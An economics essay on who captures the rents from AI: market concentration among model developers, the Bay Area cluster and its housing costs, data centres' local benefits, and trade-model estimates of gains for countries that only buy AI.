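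Axios' *Why U.S. corporate profits are surging* reports that American companies' domestic profits reached 12.2 per cent of gross domestic income in the first quarter of 2026, the highest share since the early 1950s. The Fortune Global 500, a ranking of the world's largest companies by revenue, is more useful for seeing how concentrated profits are. Brady (2026), in *The Fortune Global 500 gets top-heavy—and more powerful than ever*, reports that the top 50 companies took a third of the list's revenue in the 2025 financial year and 39 per cent of its $3.4 trillion in profits.

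The 38 technology companies on the list made $835 billion in profit on $4 trillion of revenue, or about 21 cents on the dollar. The other 462 companies made about 7 cents on the dollar. Technology firms earned a quarter of the profits with 9 per cent of the revenue. These numbers fit the superstar theory, but one good year for chips and data centres would also produce them.

### Fixed costs and the number of firms a market can hold

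Suppose an AI model costs $10 billion to build and $2 to serve each unit of use. The average cost per unit is $12 at one billion units and $3 at ten billion. To break even, a developer selling one billion units must charge four times as much for the same product as one selling ten billion.

The table shows what happens if customers buy ten billion units in total at $4 each and the developers share the market equally.

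| Number of developers | Average cost per unit | Profit of each developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 | $10 billion |
| 2 | $4 | $0 |
| 3 | $5 | −$3.3 billion |

This market has room for two developers, but neither earns a rent. Once each has spent $10 billion on its model, it would rather sell at $2.50 than lose the customer. If they undercut each other until the price reaches $2, each loses the full $10 billion.

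Now suppose that the next model costs $30 billion. If nothing else changes, even a single developer would lose $10 billion at a price of $4. If use also grows to 50 billion units, three developers can cover their costs. So the number of surviving developers depends on how fast demand for the best models grows relative to their cost. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe the same dynamic and consider it unclear which will grow faster.

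### The case for concentration in AI models

Korinek and Vipra add several reasons why a leading developer might keep its lead. One is that a general model can edit text, check code and plan a holiday, so its owner spreads the cost of training over many industries, while a specialist competitor has to recover its costs from one.

Scarce inputs favour the leaders too. Researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of computing power and where other good researchers work, so a new laboratory often has to pay extra to hire them away from its rivals. Owners of large websites can train models on data they withhold from others.

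Customers also supply data that helps improve the next model, which attracts more customers. Korinek and Vipra put little weight on this, because user data is not the main source of better quality. They also cite Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if each additional batch of data helps less than the one before.

A stronger argument that a few firms will keep the profits is that they can use AI to build AI. A laboratory with a better internal model can write code and run experiments faster, so it finishes the next model sooner and extends its lead. Google reported in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help and its owner ends up with a monopoly. But the lead grows only if further progress doesn't get harder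 too quickly. It also shrinks if the laboratory sells its best model, because rivals' engineers can then use it too. For this reason, Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could require laboratories to give outsiders quick access to their models.

Finally, a large technology company can use its power in one layer of the supply chain to gain power in another. It might give its own models better terms on its cloud, or build them into office software that millions of people already use. It can also remove a competitor without formally buying it. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence.

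### Why no developer has pulled away

So far the leaders have found it hard to stay ahead. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 laboratories had models that scored better than the original GPT-4 on a public ranking based on users' votes. The top model would beat the second-best in only about 55 per cent of comparisons. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

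Sales have also shifted between firms. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, including sales through Microsoft. Korinek and Vipra's chart of that market lists Anthropic under "others". By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was well ahead of OpenAI's.

According to newer data in the OECD policy brief on AI markets, the number of companies developing language models for reasoning, coding and similar work rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The OECD also tracks the models that offer the best quality available at each price, which it calls the AI Economic Frontier. The number of developers on this frontier has risen from two to eight in three years, and a developer typically stays there for only a few months.

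Having eight developers on the frontier is good evidence against a monopoly, but a model can reach this frontier by being cheap as well as by being the best. The eight could be two with excellent, expensive models and six with good, cheap ones. Customers also save less than the steep fall in the OECD's price index suggests, because AI agents use so many more tokens for each task that a customer's bill can rise even as the price per token falls.

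Open-weight models push prices down further, since a customer can run one for the cost of the servers. The Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies are adopting Chinese models because these are cheap, easy to customise and good enough (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

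The best Chinese open-weight models are still some months behind the best American ones. This hardly matters for summarising customer reviews, but a model that is six months better may be worth a much higher price to a bank that wants to find the holes in its software before a criminal does. American laboratories can therefore lose much of the routine work and still earn good margins on the hardest. The committee chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If Congress agreed, the ban would also shield American laboratories from some of their cheapest competition.

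Open-weight competition is vulnerable because somebody has to pay for the training. Meta could give away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising and because, as Korinek and Vipra observe, its early models weren't good enough to sell. A company in that position may be happy to give away a model that costs $100 million to train, but it will think harder about giving away one that costs $10 billion.

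Where AI rents accrue depends as much on where the competing developers are based as on how much they compete. The OECD observes that nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China. Competition among eight developers lowers their profits and leaves more for their customers, but the remaining profit still goes to the same two countries.

### How AI models differ from online platforms

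The strongest reply to this evidence of competition is that online platforms began the same way. Korinek and Vipra describe a period in which many firms entered those markets and lost money for years, until most gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. On this view, the price war among AI laboratories is only the early stage. Whether AI follows the same path depends on how similar its business is to that of online platforms.

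| Feature | Online platforms | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost falls with scale | Yes | Yes, and the fixed cost is growing much faster |
| Product improves when other people join | Strongly | Hardly at all |
| Cost of serving one more user | Close to zero | Significant, especially for agents |
| User data improves the product | Yes | Yes, but it isn't the main source of progress |
| Customers stay out of habit | Yes | Yes for chatbots, less for businesses that connect by programming interface |
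| Product helps to build its successor | Rarely | Increasingly |

Network effects are the biggest difference between Facebook and ChatGPT. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, so a better rival with no users was useless to them. A ChatGPT user gains almost nothing when a neighbour signs up, and can switch to Claude without persuading anyone else to move.

The other important difference is the cost of serving customers. Once a search engine has paid for its engineers and servers, it keeps nearly all the revenue from one more search. In the example with the $10 billion model, the developer sells a unit for $4 and spends $2 on serving the customer, much of which goes to cloud companies and chipmakers. Even a dominant AI developer would therefore share more of its revenue with suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea than Google and Facebook ever had to.

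Platform-style concentration looks more likely in applications, where the OECD expects network effects as well as lock-in. An assistant that stores a company's documents and a record of its habits, and connects to its other software, is much harder to replace than the model inside it. By late 2024, OpenAI's customers had created more than 100,000 custom versions of ChatGPT, some with links to outside services. Korinek and Vipra thought this might be the first step towards turning ChatGPT into a platform. If so, a developer could earn platform-like profits even if its model is no better than its rivals'.

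### Rents for firms that use AI

Firms that use AI better than their rivals can also earn rents, even in countries that have no important AI developer.

In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) study whether large users of AI will gain at the expense of small ones. In their model, a firm must pay a fixed cost before it can use AI. Large firms adopt it first because they can spread that cost over more sales. As AI gets cheaper, these firms use more of it and take customers from their rivals, but smaller firms also start using it and win customers back. When few firms use AI, the large firms gain more than the new adopters win back, so sales become more concentrated. After about 15 per cent of firms have adopted it, the new adopters win back more and concentration falls.

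The researchers cite a Census Bureau survey in which about 18 per cent of American businesses already use AI, so they expect concentration to fall from here. Past data fit that expectation reasonably well. They measured AI use by the share of advertised jobs that require AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, the largest firm's share of sales rose much more in industries where AI use grew quickly. Between 2019 and 2025, that link almost disappeared.

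But the 15 per cent figure is fragile. The researchers chose several parameters to match the model to the current American economy, and their simulated economy has an adoption rate of 15.2 per cent, almost exactly at the peak. Surveys of adoption differ widely. In one that Firooz and colleagues mention, executives in four countries put the share of firms using AI at about 70 per cent. If the researchers had matched the model to that number, the turning point would probably be somewhere else. The sales data also cover only listed companies, so they would miss a small private firm that used AI to catch up.

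Lower concentration doesn't necessarily mean lower margins. In the model, when adoption spreads because AI gets cheaper, the average markup keeps rising, since firms pass on only part of their cost savings to customers. In the American data, industries where AI hiring grew faster also had faster growth in markups in both periods.

We can learn little from the model about the profits of AI developers, because Firooz and colleagues assume most of the answer. Each developer charges 50 per cent more than its production cost, but new developers keep entering until that margin only just covers the cost of entry, so none earns a lasting rent. Korinek and Vipra doubt that developers can enter so freely.

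The OECD study *Competition in the age of AI* (Calligaris and colleagues, 2026) used data on individual firms and found no significant increase in market power among those that adopted older, non-generative AI. For generative AI, it has only descriptive evidence on which firms are exposed to the technology. This evidence suggests opportunities for smaller firms, but also advantages for firms that already had strong capabilities.

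The results for companies that develop AI look more like the superstar story. Markups grew faster where firms took out AI patents, particularly in information and communications technology, the sector that sells AI. Sales were also more concentrated where there was AI innovation. Start-ups attract plenty of venture capital, but large incumbents often buy them, so the number of new AI companies may overstate how much independent competition will last.

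These are correlations, and patents are an imperfect measure in an industry where firms keep many of their best ideas secret. Firooz and colleagues' finding that markups rise with AI hiring does not fit easily with the OECD result for users. The difference may come from the data, since a firm that advertises for AI specialists may be building its own systems as well as using other people's. If so, the rising markups belong at least partly to AI makers, and ordinary users of AI have gained less market power than the American figures suggest.

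## Will the gains stay in a few cities?

If AI developers keep large profits, much of the money will arrive first where their founders and staff live. For most American laboratories that means the San Francisco Bay Area, one of the most expensive regions in the world. They deliver their main product over the internet, so they could rent offices far more cheaply in Kansas City. How long the gains stay in the Bay Area depends on what the laboratories get in return for the higher cost.

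### Why firms crowd together

Agglomeration economies are the productivity gains that firms and workers get from being near one another. *Micro-foundations of Urban Agglomeration Economies* (Duranton and Puga, 2003) sorts them into gains from sharing, matching and learning.

Firms in a cluster share suppliers. A law firm that handles nothing but AI licences can cover its fixed costs only if it has many AI companies as clients, and the AI companies do better with a specialist than with a general lawyer. In one of Duranton and Puga's models, a city's output in an industry is

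output = L^(1 + ε)

where L is the amount of labour in the industry and ε measures how much firms gain from a wider choice of suppliers. If ε is 0.05, doubling the workforce raises output by 107 per cent, so each worker produces about 3.5 per cent more.

Matching works through the job market. Perhaps a dozen employers in the world need an engineer who specialises in connecting thousands of processors. If six of them are in one city, she can change jobs without moving house, and they can fill vacancies quickly.

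Learning, or what people pick up from colleagues, former colleagues and neighbours, is the hardest of these gains to observe. Puga (2009), in *The magnitude and causes of agglomeration economies*, judged that economists had good models of sharing and matching but did not understand learning well enough.

Against all this stand high rents and long commutes, and a city's size reflects the balance between the two.

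Krugman (1991), in *Increasing Returns and Economic Geography*, explained why one place wins when another would have done as well. He imagined two regions that start out the same. Farmers stay on their land, factory workers move to wherever their pay buys more, and transport uses up part of every factory good that crosses between the regions. If a few workers move from the west to the east, this happens:

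1. Eastern factories have more customers nearby, so they can pay higher wages.
2. They also have more competitors for the custom of eastern farmers, which pushes wages down.
3. Fewer of the goods in eastern shops come from far away, so prices fall and a given wage buys more.

If the first and third effects outweigh the second, more workers follow until all the factories are in the east. Otherwise the movers go home. Concentration becomes more likely when transport gets cheaper, when large factories have a bigger cost advantage, or when people spend more of their income on factory goods. When the effects nearly balance, a slightly larger population is enough to decide which region gets the factories.

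Seattle's software industry shows how a small accident can have lasting effects. Microsoft began in Albuquerque, where its main clients were. In 1979 its founders moved it to Seattle to be near their families, although Albuquerque then had the more developed software industry. By 2007 Seattle had 8.3 per cent of all American inventors in computer science.

Krugman's mechanism only partly fits AI. An AI model can be sent across a continent at almost no cost, and in his two-region economy free transport would equalize real wages, so workers would have no reason to move. He also deliberately left out learning between firms because it is hard to measure. If AI laboratories need to be close together, the reason must be the people who work in them.

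### Are people more productive in a cluster?

Moretti (2019), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, tried to measure this with every American patent filed between 1971 and 2007 and later granted. He defined a cluster as all the inventors in one city, research field and year. Comparing inventors in big and small clusters would be misleading, because the best may choose to work in big clusters like San Francisco. So he followed 109,846 prolific inventors over time and measured how each one's productivity changed with the size of their cluster.

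He found that an inventor produces about 5 per cent more patents per year in a cluster twice as large, and about 16 per cent more in one ten times as large (an elasticity of 0.0662). These gains are modest, but clusters differ enormously in size. In computer science, the Bay Area had 865 times as many inventors as Gainesville, Florida, the median cluster. Inventors' output rose after they moved to larger clusters, not before, which counts against the idea that big clusters merely hire people whose output is already rising.

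Moretti ran a separate test using the decline of Kodak, which employed about half the inventors in Rochester, New York, in 1996. Digital photography then destroyed Kodak's market for film, for reasons that had little to do with Rochester, and the city's cluster shrank by 49 per cent relative to other cities. Between 1996 and 2007, Rochester inventors who worked for other firms, outside photography, became about 20 per cent less productive compared with similar inventors elsewhere. The elasticity implies a fall of only about 4 per cent when a cluster halves. Rochester's inventors probably lost other things when Kodak shrank, such as local suppliers and investors, so the case is better evidence that clusters raise productivity than of how much they raise it.

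Moretti also estimated that the United States would produce about 11 per cent fewer patents if inventors in each field were spread evenly across its cities. Losses among inventors in cities such as San Francisco would outweigh gains in cities such as Memphis.

A newer study casts doubt on the city's role. In *Innovation Spillovers Within Firms and Within Cities*, Jin, Kermani and colleagues (2026) linked patents to the job histories of more than 500,000 inventors, so they could include years in which someone patented nothing. Using Moretti's approach, they too found that inventors do better in larger clusters. They then counted colleagues in the same firm separately from inventors elsewhere in the city, and allowed for some firms being better than others. The effect of the city dropped to roughly zero, but the effect of colleagues was large, with 10 per cent more inventors in a firm raising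 each one's citation-weighted output by 2.2 per cent. They conclude that most of the apparent benefit of the city comes from good firms and good inventors choosing the same places.

These are conference results, and the researchers could match only about a third of inventors to a job history. But if they are right, an AI laboratory could move to Denver with all its staff and lose very little. Persuading the staff to move would be difficult, since each of them would be leaving a city with many other possible employers. Jin and colleagues accept that cities may still have this hiring advantage.

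They also found that firms with more inventors produce more founders of new companies. Founders often stay where they know people. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI after a disagreement and started their company in San Francisco, where OpenAI is also based.

### The record of earlier technologies

For much of the twentieth century, poorer American regions were catching up with richer ones. This stopped in the 1980s, and the gap widened as online platforms grew. *The Case for Growth Centers* (Atkinson, Muro and Whiton, 2019) tracked jobs in the 13 industries that rely most on research and scientific staff. Boston, San Francisco, San Jose, Seattle and San Diego accounted for more than 90 per cent of the growth in these jobs between 2005 and 2017, and their share of the total rose from 17.6 to 22.8 per cent.

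The 90 per cent is a net figure, so gains in some cities cancel losses in others. According to Brookings' appendices to *The Case for Growth Centers*, the New York area gained 7,162 innovation jobs over the period but still lost share, while Chicago lost 12,582 jobs. The rise of about five points in the leaders' share is a fairer measure, and it is still a big shift for 12 years.

High costs in the leading US cities pushed some work out, but much of it went abroad instead of to other parts of the country. Atkinson and colleagues argue that companies seeking lower costs went to Bangalore, Shanghai, Taipei or Vancouver because cities like Indianapolis and Detroit had no comparable cluster. This is the encouraging side of the platform era for other countries, although it mainly helped places that already had engineers.

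New technologies eventually spread, but slowly. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, searched patents for phrases that did not exist before 1970, such as "cloud computing", and found 51 million online job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned at least one of these technologies. Silicon Valley and the corridor from Boston to Washington produced 56 per cent of the technologies that mattered most to businesses. The paper's measure of how unevenly the related jobs are spread across the United States falls by 18.5 per cent in the first ten years after a technology takes off. At that pace it would take more than 50 years for the jobs to spread out completely.

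Jobs that involve using a technology are the first to spread beyond the place where it was invented, and they need less education. Research, development and production stay near that place for decades. So the work that spreads fastest tends to pay least, and the places that receive it get a smaller share of the rent than of the jobs.

### Where the AI jobs are

The Brookings Institution's *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) sorts 195 American metropolitan areas into six tiers, using 14 measures of AI talent, research and use. The top tier contains only San Francisco and San Jose, and the second contains 28 "Star Hubs". The two lowest tiers hold 122 of the 195 areas. The Bay Area had 13 per cent of all AI job postings but only 2.7 per cent of metropolitan employment, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Fort Worth Metro Named ‘AI Star Hub’ in Brookings Report*. The top 30 areas had two-thirds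 of the postings.

A more recent count, *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (CBRE, 2026), finds 37 per cent of American AI jobs in the Bay Area, New York, Seattle and Washington. CBRE is a property company that earns money from letting offices in these cities, so it has a reason to talk up their prospects. Its figures for June 2026 include Canada, where Toronto has almost as many AI workers as Washington.

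| Area | AI workers |
|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 98,699 |
| New York | 67,949 |
| Seattle | 41,591 |
| Washington, D.C. | 33,515 |
| Toronto | 33,419 |
| United States and Canada | 751,000 |

The Bay Area has 13 per cent of this total. Brookings found the same share a year earlier with different data, which makes the number easier to trust. But the share seems to be falling. The region added a little over 20,000 AI jobs in a year, growth of about a quarter, while the total for both countries grew by 45 per cent. On those figures, the Bay Area's share was about 15 per cent the year before. Some of the growth elsewhere may come from companies relabelling ordinary software jobs as AI jobs, but that happens in San Francisco too.

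New York and Washington both lost share of innovation jobs in the platform era but now rank second and fourth for AI, probably because banks and government contractors employ many of the AI workers there. The geography of AI therefore differs somewhat from that of platforms, and AI jobs seem to be following the usual pattern of starting in a few places and slowly spreading.

Distance has slowed that spread in the past. Hunt, Cockburn and Bessen (2024), in *Is Distance from Innovation a Barrier to the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence?*, identified AI hotspots, places that had published many AI papers and patents before 2007. They measured how quickly the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills grew up to 2019 in 722 American commuting zones, areas within which people live and work. Being 200 kilometres further from the nearest hotspot reduced that growth by 17 per cent of the median.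 For software developers, who adapt AI to new uses, the reduction was 27 per cent.

Hunt and colleagues found that travel times and time zones made no difference once they had allowed for distance, so missed meetings don't seem to explain why distance matters. State borders accounted for a fifth of the effect. Americans are much less likely to move to another state than to an equally distant place in their own, so knowledge may spread slowly across state lines because the people who have it rarely move across them. The study found only weak signs that distance slowed the use of AI, as opposed to its development. Its data also end before ChatGPT, when a hospital or insurer that wanted AI usually had to build some of it, whereas now it can buy a subscription.

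### Why company value is more concentrated than jobs

The Bay Area's share of the AI industry depends enormously on what one counts.

| Measure | Bay Area share |
|---|---|
| AI jobs in the United States and Canada, June 2026 | 13% |
| AI venture deals worldwide, 2025 | 22% |
| AI venture funding worldwide, 2025 | 60% |
| Value of private AI companies worldwide, end of 2025 | 91% |

The funding figures are from The AI Economy's *Half of All VC Dollars Went to AI in 2025*, which reports that AI companies raised $211 billion from venture investors, $126 billion of it in the Bay Area. The average Bay Area deal was about five times as large as the average deal elsewhere. The last row is from *Unicorn Market Cap 2026*, a post on the investor Gil's blog. It covers only companies that were still private, so it leaves out Nvidia, which is also in the Bay Area, as well as TSMC and SK hynix. It also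 relies on the price investors paid in the latest funding round, which may have been too high. Even so, no plausible correction would bring the 91 per cent figure close to 13 per cent.

The gap exists because a few AI companies account for most of the sector's value, while AI jobs are spread over thousands of employers. A bank in Charlotte that hires 200 machine-learning engineers adds 200 jobs to North Carolina's count but doesn't change the value of the state's AI companies. When a laboratory in San Francisco doubles in value, the whole increase counts toward San Francisco's total, even if the laboratory has hired no one and some of its staff work in London.

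Investors' habits widen the gap. According to PitchBook's *AI Megadeals and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025), funds of $500 million or more now hold almost 59 per cent of the money that American venture investors have yet to spend, up from about 40 per cent a decade ago. A fund of that size can't easily invest its money in cheques of $2 million, so it looks for companies that need hundreds of millions, which are the ones training large models. Start-ups are appearing in more places, but more than 70 per cent of the AI venture money in North America goes to the Bay Area, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026).

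A company's owners are harder to locate than its headquarters. A venture fund in California invests partly on behalf of pension funds and universities elsewhere, and, as earlier sections showed, shareholders can live far from the company. But founders and early employees usually hold large stakes in a young company, and they live nearby. Once the company lists on the stock market, they can eventually sell to investors anywhere. Buyers in Oslo or Tokyo then receive the future profits on those shares, but the gain up to the sale has already gone to people in the Bay Area.

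### How much of it goes to staff and landlords?

Suppose an engineer would take a job in Denver for $180,000, but an AI lab pays her $300,000 to work in San Francisco, where rent on a similar flat is $24,000 a year higher. Before tax, she keeps $96,000 of the extra $120,000 and her landlord gets the rest. If AI labs hire thousands more engineers like her and builders add few homes, the landlord's share grows.

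The salary in this example is realistic. Crunchbase News reports that advertised jobs at the leading laboratories commonly start at $300,000, and that a two-bedroom flat in San Francisco rents for about $4,000 a month. That rent would take 16 per cent of the engineer's salary, compared with 35 per cent of the Bay Area's median household income of $137,100. The region's median house cost $1.45 million in May 2026, according to Goff, who writes a continuing review of research on cities. That is more than ten times the median household income, compared with a national ratio of 5.5 in 2022.

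CBRE ranks the Bay Area only ninth most expensive among the top 50 North American technology markets when it compares rents with technology workers' pay, so the area is reasonably affordable for those workers. Teachers and nurses face similar rents without the salaries, and those who rent pay landlords more because of the success of an industry they don't work in. But a nurse who bought her house in 1995 may well have gained more from the technology industry than many people who work in it. The state of California also benefits, because it taxes both salaries and gains on shares.

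AI can be only part of the reason for these prices. Bay Area housing was very expensive long before ChatGPT, and the region's total technology workforce has shrunk by 6 per cent since 2022. Demand from AI companies is now replacing some of the demand from older technology firms. The same is happening with offices. AI companies have accounted for 30 per cent of leasing in San Francisco since 2019, almost 11 million square feet, but they raise rents only once they have filled the space that others left.

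High housing costs may also affect which jobs survive. The American Economic Association's *IT investment and the earnings distribution* (2026) summarises work by Eeckhout, Hedtrich and Pinheiro, who observed that a computer costs about the same everywhere but a bookkeeper costs much more in New York, because she has to live nearby. Firms in expensive cities therefore have more reason to replace bookkeepers with computers, and routine office jobs did disappear faster in those cities between 1990 and 2015. The economists estimate that cheaper information technology explains about 30 per cent of the difference. In their model, cheaper technology makes scientists and engineers more useful.

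Hedtrich expects AI's effects to be especially strong in expensive cities too. San Francisco would then keep its researchers but lose some of its payroll workers, and the AI rents would go to fewer residents.

### What a data centre leaves behind

Computing, by contrast, has spread beyond these cities. Laboratories build data centres where they can get electricity, land and permission to build, which is rarely in central San Francisco. Users don't notice the delay when a model runs in the next state, and training can happen far from any customers.

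Data centres bring little permanent work. A 100-megawatt data centre costs about $3.8 billion at the roughly $38 a watt that Nishball and colleagues calculated for Nvidia's newest system. Suppose it employs 150 technicians, electricians and guards at $90,000 each, figures that are invented but not extreme.

| Yearly amount | Rough size | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing out of equipment and building over five years | $760 million | Chip and server makers, builders |
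| Electricity at $60 a megawatt-hour | $53 million | Power companies |
| Permanent wages | $13.5 million | Local staff |

The host town gets less than 2 per cent of the total in wages, and the investment comes to about $25 million per permanent job. Construction brings many more workers, but only for a year or two. Most of the $3.8 billion goes to companies in California, Taiwan and South Korea for processors and memory.

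Moretti's results suggest that data centres will bring few indirect benefits to the places that host them. Clusters grow when skilled people work near one another, and a data centre employs too few of them to start one. Land is also less valuable than in San Francisco, except at sites with a good grid connection.

A state may give back part of what it receives through subsidies. Moretti lists subsidies that American states have offered technology firms, including $1.3 billion from Nevada for a Tesla factory and $3 billion from Wisconsin for Foxconn. Places with the least technology industry usually make the most generous offers. A state that competes this way for a data centre with 150 jobs can easily spend more than it gets, and residents who fear higher electricity bills may then oppose the project.

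### Could AI undo the clusters?

Goff expects AI to weaken the advantage of large cities. Earlier inventions such as the telephone and the internet made it easier to reach people who knew the answer to a question, but people kept moving to the cities where those experts lived. AI can answer the question itself. If young professionals move to big cities partly to learn from experienced ones, a good AI system in a small town removes part of their reason to move.

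The best direct evidence is a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of about 5,000 customer support agents. An AI assistant raised their productivity by 14 per cent on average and by 34 per cent among novices, but hardly at all among the most experienced. The researchers think the assistant passed on what the best agents did, which is very close to what economists mean by learning from neighbours.

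Goff also thinks the city advantage was smaller than it looked to begin with. One study that corrects for ambitious people choosing big cities found that the extra pay for working in an American city fell from 16.2 per cent in 1950 to about 5 per cent in 2010. Without the correction, the 2010 figure seems to be above 35 per cent. This agrees with what Jin and colleagues found for inventors.

I find this convincing for accountants, lawyers and programmers in ordinary firms, but much less so for the people who build AI. The support agents were learning skills that others already had, while AI researchers are trying to find something nobody knows. Goff cites work on 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications in which remote teams were less likely to make breakthroughs than teams in one place. Crunchbase News reports that most of OpenAI's open jobs are in San Francisco and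 that Anthropic expects all staff in the office at least a quarter of the time. These companies know as well as anyone what AI can do for remote work, and they still pay very high salaries to bring people to an expensive city.

AI can spread work across more places while its rents stay concentrated. An accountant in Ohio may use AI to win clients from a firm in New York, and that gain would stay in Ohio, but both would still pay a laboratory in San Francisco for the AI. If AI eventually does most of the research, laboratories will have less reason to be near each other, but the profits will then go to whoever owns the models and chips, with less going to researchers' salaries and San Francisco housing.

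Across cities, GDP per person rises with population N roughly as N^β, with β usually between 0.05 and 0.10. Goff predicts that β will be at least 0.01 lower in 2035 than in 2025. A fall of 0.01 would be small. If β fell from 0.10 to 0.09, the gap in GDP per person between a city and one half its size would shrink from about 7.2 per cent to 6.4 per cent. Goff acknowledges that estimates of β can change a good deal depending on how researchers draw a city's boundaries.

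Another of Goff's suggestions is better, and economists could test it now. Young workers gain the most from big cities, probably because they have the most to learn. If AI is replacing that kind of learning, the extra pay for young people in big cities should shrink fastest in the industries that use AI most. Researchers would need to follow the same people as they move, as Moretti did, to tell whether big cities are raising pay less or different people are moving there. Patents could provide a similar check on inventors, but they take years to appear.

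The earliest sign that the AI industry was spreading beyond its cluster would probably appear in the laboratories' job advertisements. If a laboratory started offering the same salary in Denver as in San Francisco, and filled the Denver jobs, it would have decided that the cluster was no longer worth paying more for.

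## How much do countries that only buy AI gain?

Most countries have no leading AI laboratory and no advanced chip factory, so they will gain from AI mainly by using it. The Brazilian firm in the first section paid $100 for a service worth $160 to it, so it gained $60. If buyers everywhere gain that much, it matters less that the profits go to California, Taiwan and South Korea.

### How much innovators usually keep

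The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators have kept only about 2.2 per cent of the value their innovations created since the Second World War. According to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an innovator captures about 7 per cent of the value at first, and that profit then shrinks by about 20 per cent a year. The value to everyone else lasts much longer. These figures give 2.2 per cent if future gains are discounted at about 9 per cent a year.

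Investors have sometimes expected firms to keep far more of the value they create. The NBER digest reports that the value of "new economy" firms rose by close to $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000, which would have made sense if those firms could keep 90 per cent of the value they created. Share prices then collapsed.

Nordhaus's figure is an average over nearly the whole American economy, and AI could differ. If AI companies captured 30 per cent of the value at first and lost only 5 per cent of that profit each year, they would keep about 19 per cent of the value overall. Model developers, whose leads last only months, seem to fit Nordhaus's pattern better than chipmakers or sellers of office software do.

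An importing country also has to count the part of the price that covers servers, electricity and salaries abroad, not just the excess profit. In Nordhaus's data, most such costs were income for other Americans.

### A trade model of the gains

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, estimate how much AI will add to incomes in OECD and G20 countries over ten years. The researchers, from the OECD and Harvard's Growth Lab, begin with the productivity of each industry in each country:

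productivity gain = gain per task × share of tasks exposed to AI × rise in AI adoption

They set the gain per task at 30 per cent, the average of the three most precise experimental estimates. Results in the experiments range from 14 per cent in customer service to 56 per cent in coding. A task counts as exposed if AI can make it at least 50 per cent faster. With 2023 models, 20 per cent of tasks in India and 40 per cent in Luxembourg are exposed, and the shares are higher if companies build extra software around the models.

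Adoption means regular use in a firm's main business, which is much rarer than trying out a chatbot. About 7 per cent of firms in Ireland and 0.2 per cent in Mexico have adopted AI in this sense. Filippucci and colleagues assume that adoption will follow the S-shaped path of earlier technologies, with a slow scenario based on electricity, a medium one based on computers and the internet, and a fast one based on mobile phones. On these assumptions, between 30 and 60 per cent of firms in the leading countries would use AI this way by 2034, but only 2 to 10 per cent in Mexico and Colombia.

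In finance, for example, AI can help with about 48 per cent of tasks. If adoption rises by 35 percentage points, productivity in the industry rises by about 5 per cent over the decade (0.30 × 0.48 × 0.35). If adoption rises by 5 points, productivity rises by 0.7 per cent.

The researchers then put these gains into a model of the world economy with 76 countries and 45 industries, linked by trade data for 2019. Trade affects a country's income in three ways:

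1. Imports get cheaper when foreign suppliers use AI, which helps households and the firms that buy foreign parts and services.
2. Exporters gain customers if they adopt AI quickly, and lose them or have to cut prices if their competitors adopt it faster.
3. Firms that buy from foreign companies with advanced AI may learn from them and adopt it sooner.

The main results include only the first two. The table shows the smallest and largest gains among OECD countries, in percentage points of extra annual growth in income per person.

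| | Slow adoption | Medium adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gain | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Largest gain | 0.4 | 0.95 | 1.2 |

In the central (medium) case, AI would make people about 10 per cent richer after ten years in the country that gains most and 1 per cent richer in the one that gains least. The United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg are near the top because they have large finance and technology industries. Mexico and Colombia are at the bottom.

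India and China seem to do well, with gains of 0.4 to 1 point, but this depends on which adoption estimates are used. Filippucci and colleagues' own prediction method gives India an adoption rate of 0.04 per cent, while several informal surveys put Indian and Chinese adoption about 50 per cent above the American level. They mostly use the survey figures. With the predicted rate, India would probably be among the countries that gain least.

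Cheaper imports provide up to half of the total gain from AI in Central and Eastern Europe, and sometimes more in Latin America. But countries that adopt no AI themselves lose most of this benefit. Filippucci and colleagues estimated what would happen if one country at a time adopted no AI while all the others did. The median OECD country would gain only about 0.03 points a year, or 0.3 per cent after a decade. Its imports would get cheaper, but its exporters would lose sales to foreign firms that use AI, which would cancel most of the gain. Britain, which exports a lot of financial services, and Israel, which exports software, would each lose about 0.2 points a year.

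Learning from trading partners might help countries that lag behind in AI. When the researchers assume that knowledge about AI spreads through trade as slowly as knowledge about patented inventions has, this learning makes little difference. When they assume that it spreads six times as fast, Mexico's gain triples. But they chose the faster rate to make four Latin American countries adopt AI at about the pace of the slowest EU members. The tripling therefore shows how much Mexico would gain from faster adoption, not how likely faster adoption is.

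### Fees and lost exports

Filippucci and colleagues leave the supply and cost of AI out of their model, so firms that adopt AI become more productive without paying for it, and no AI rents go abroad. They justify this by arguing that competition among AI suppliers should pass the gains on to users through low prices, but they accept that strong and lasting monopolies would change the results.

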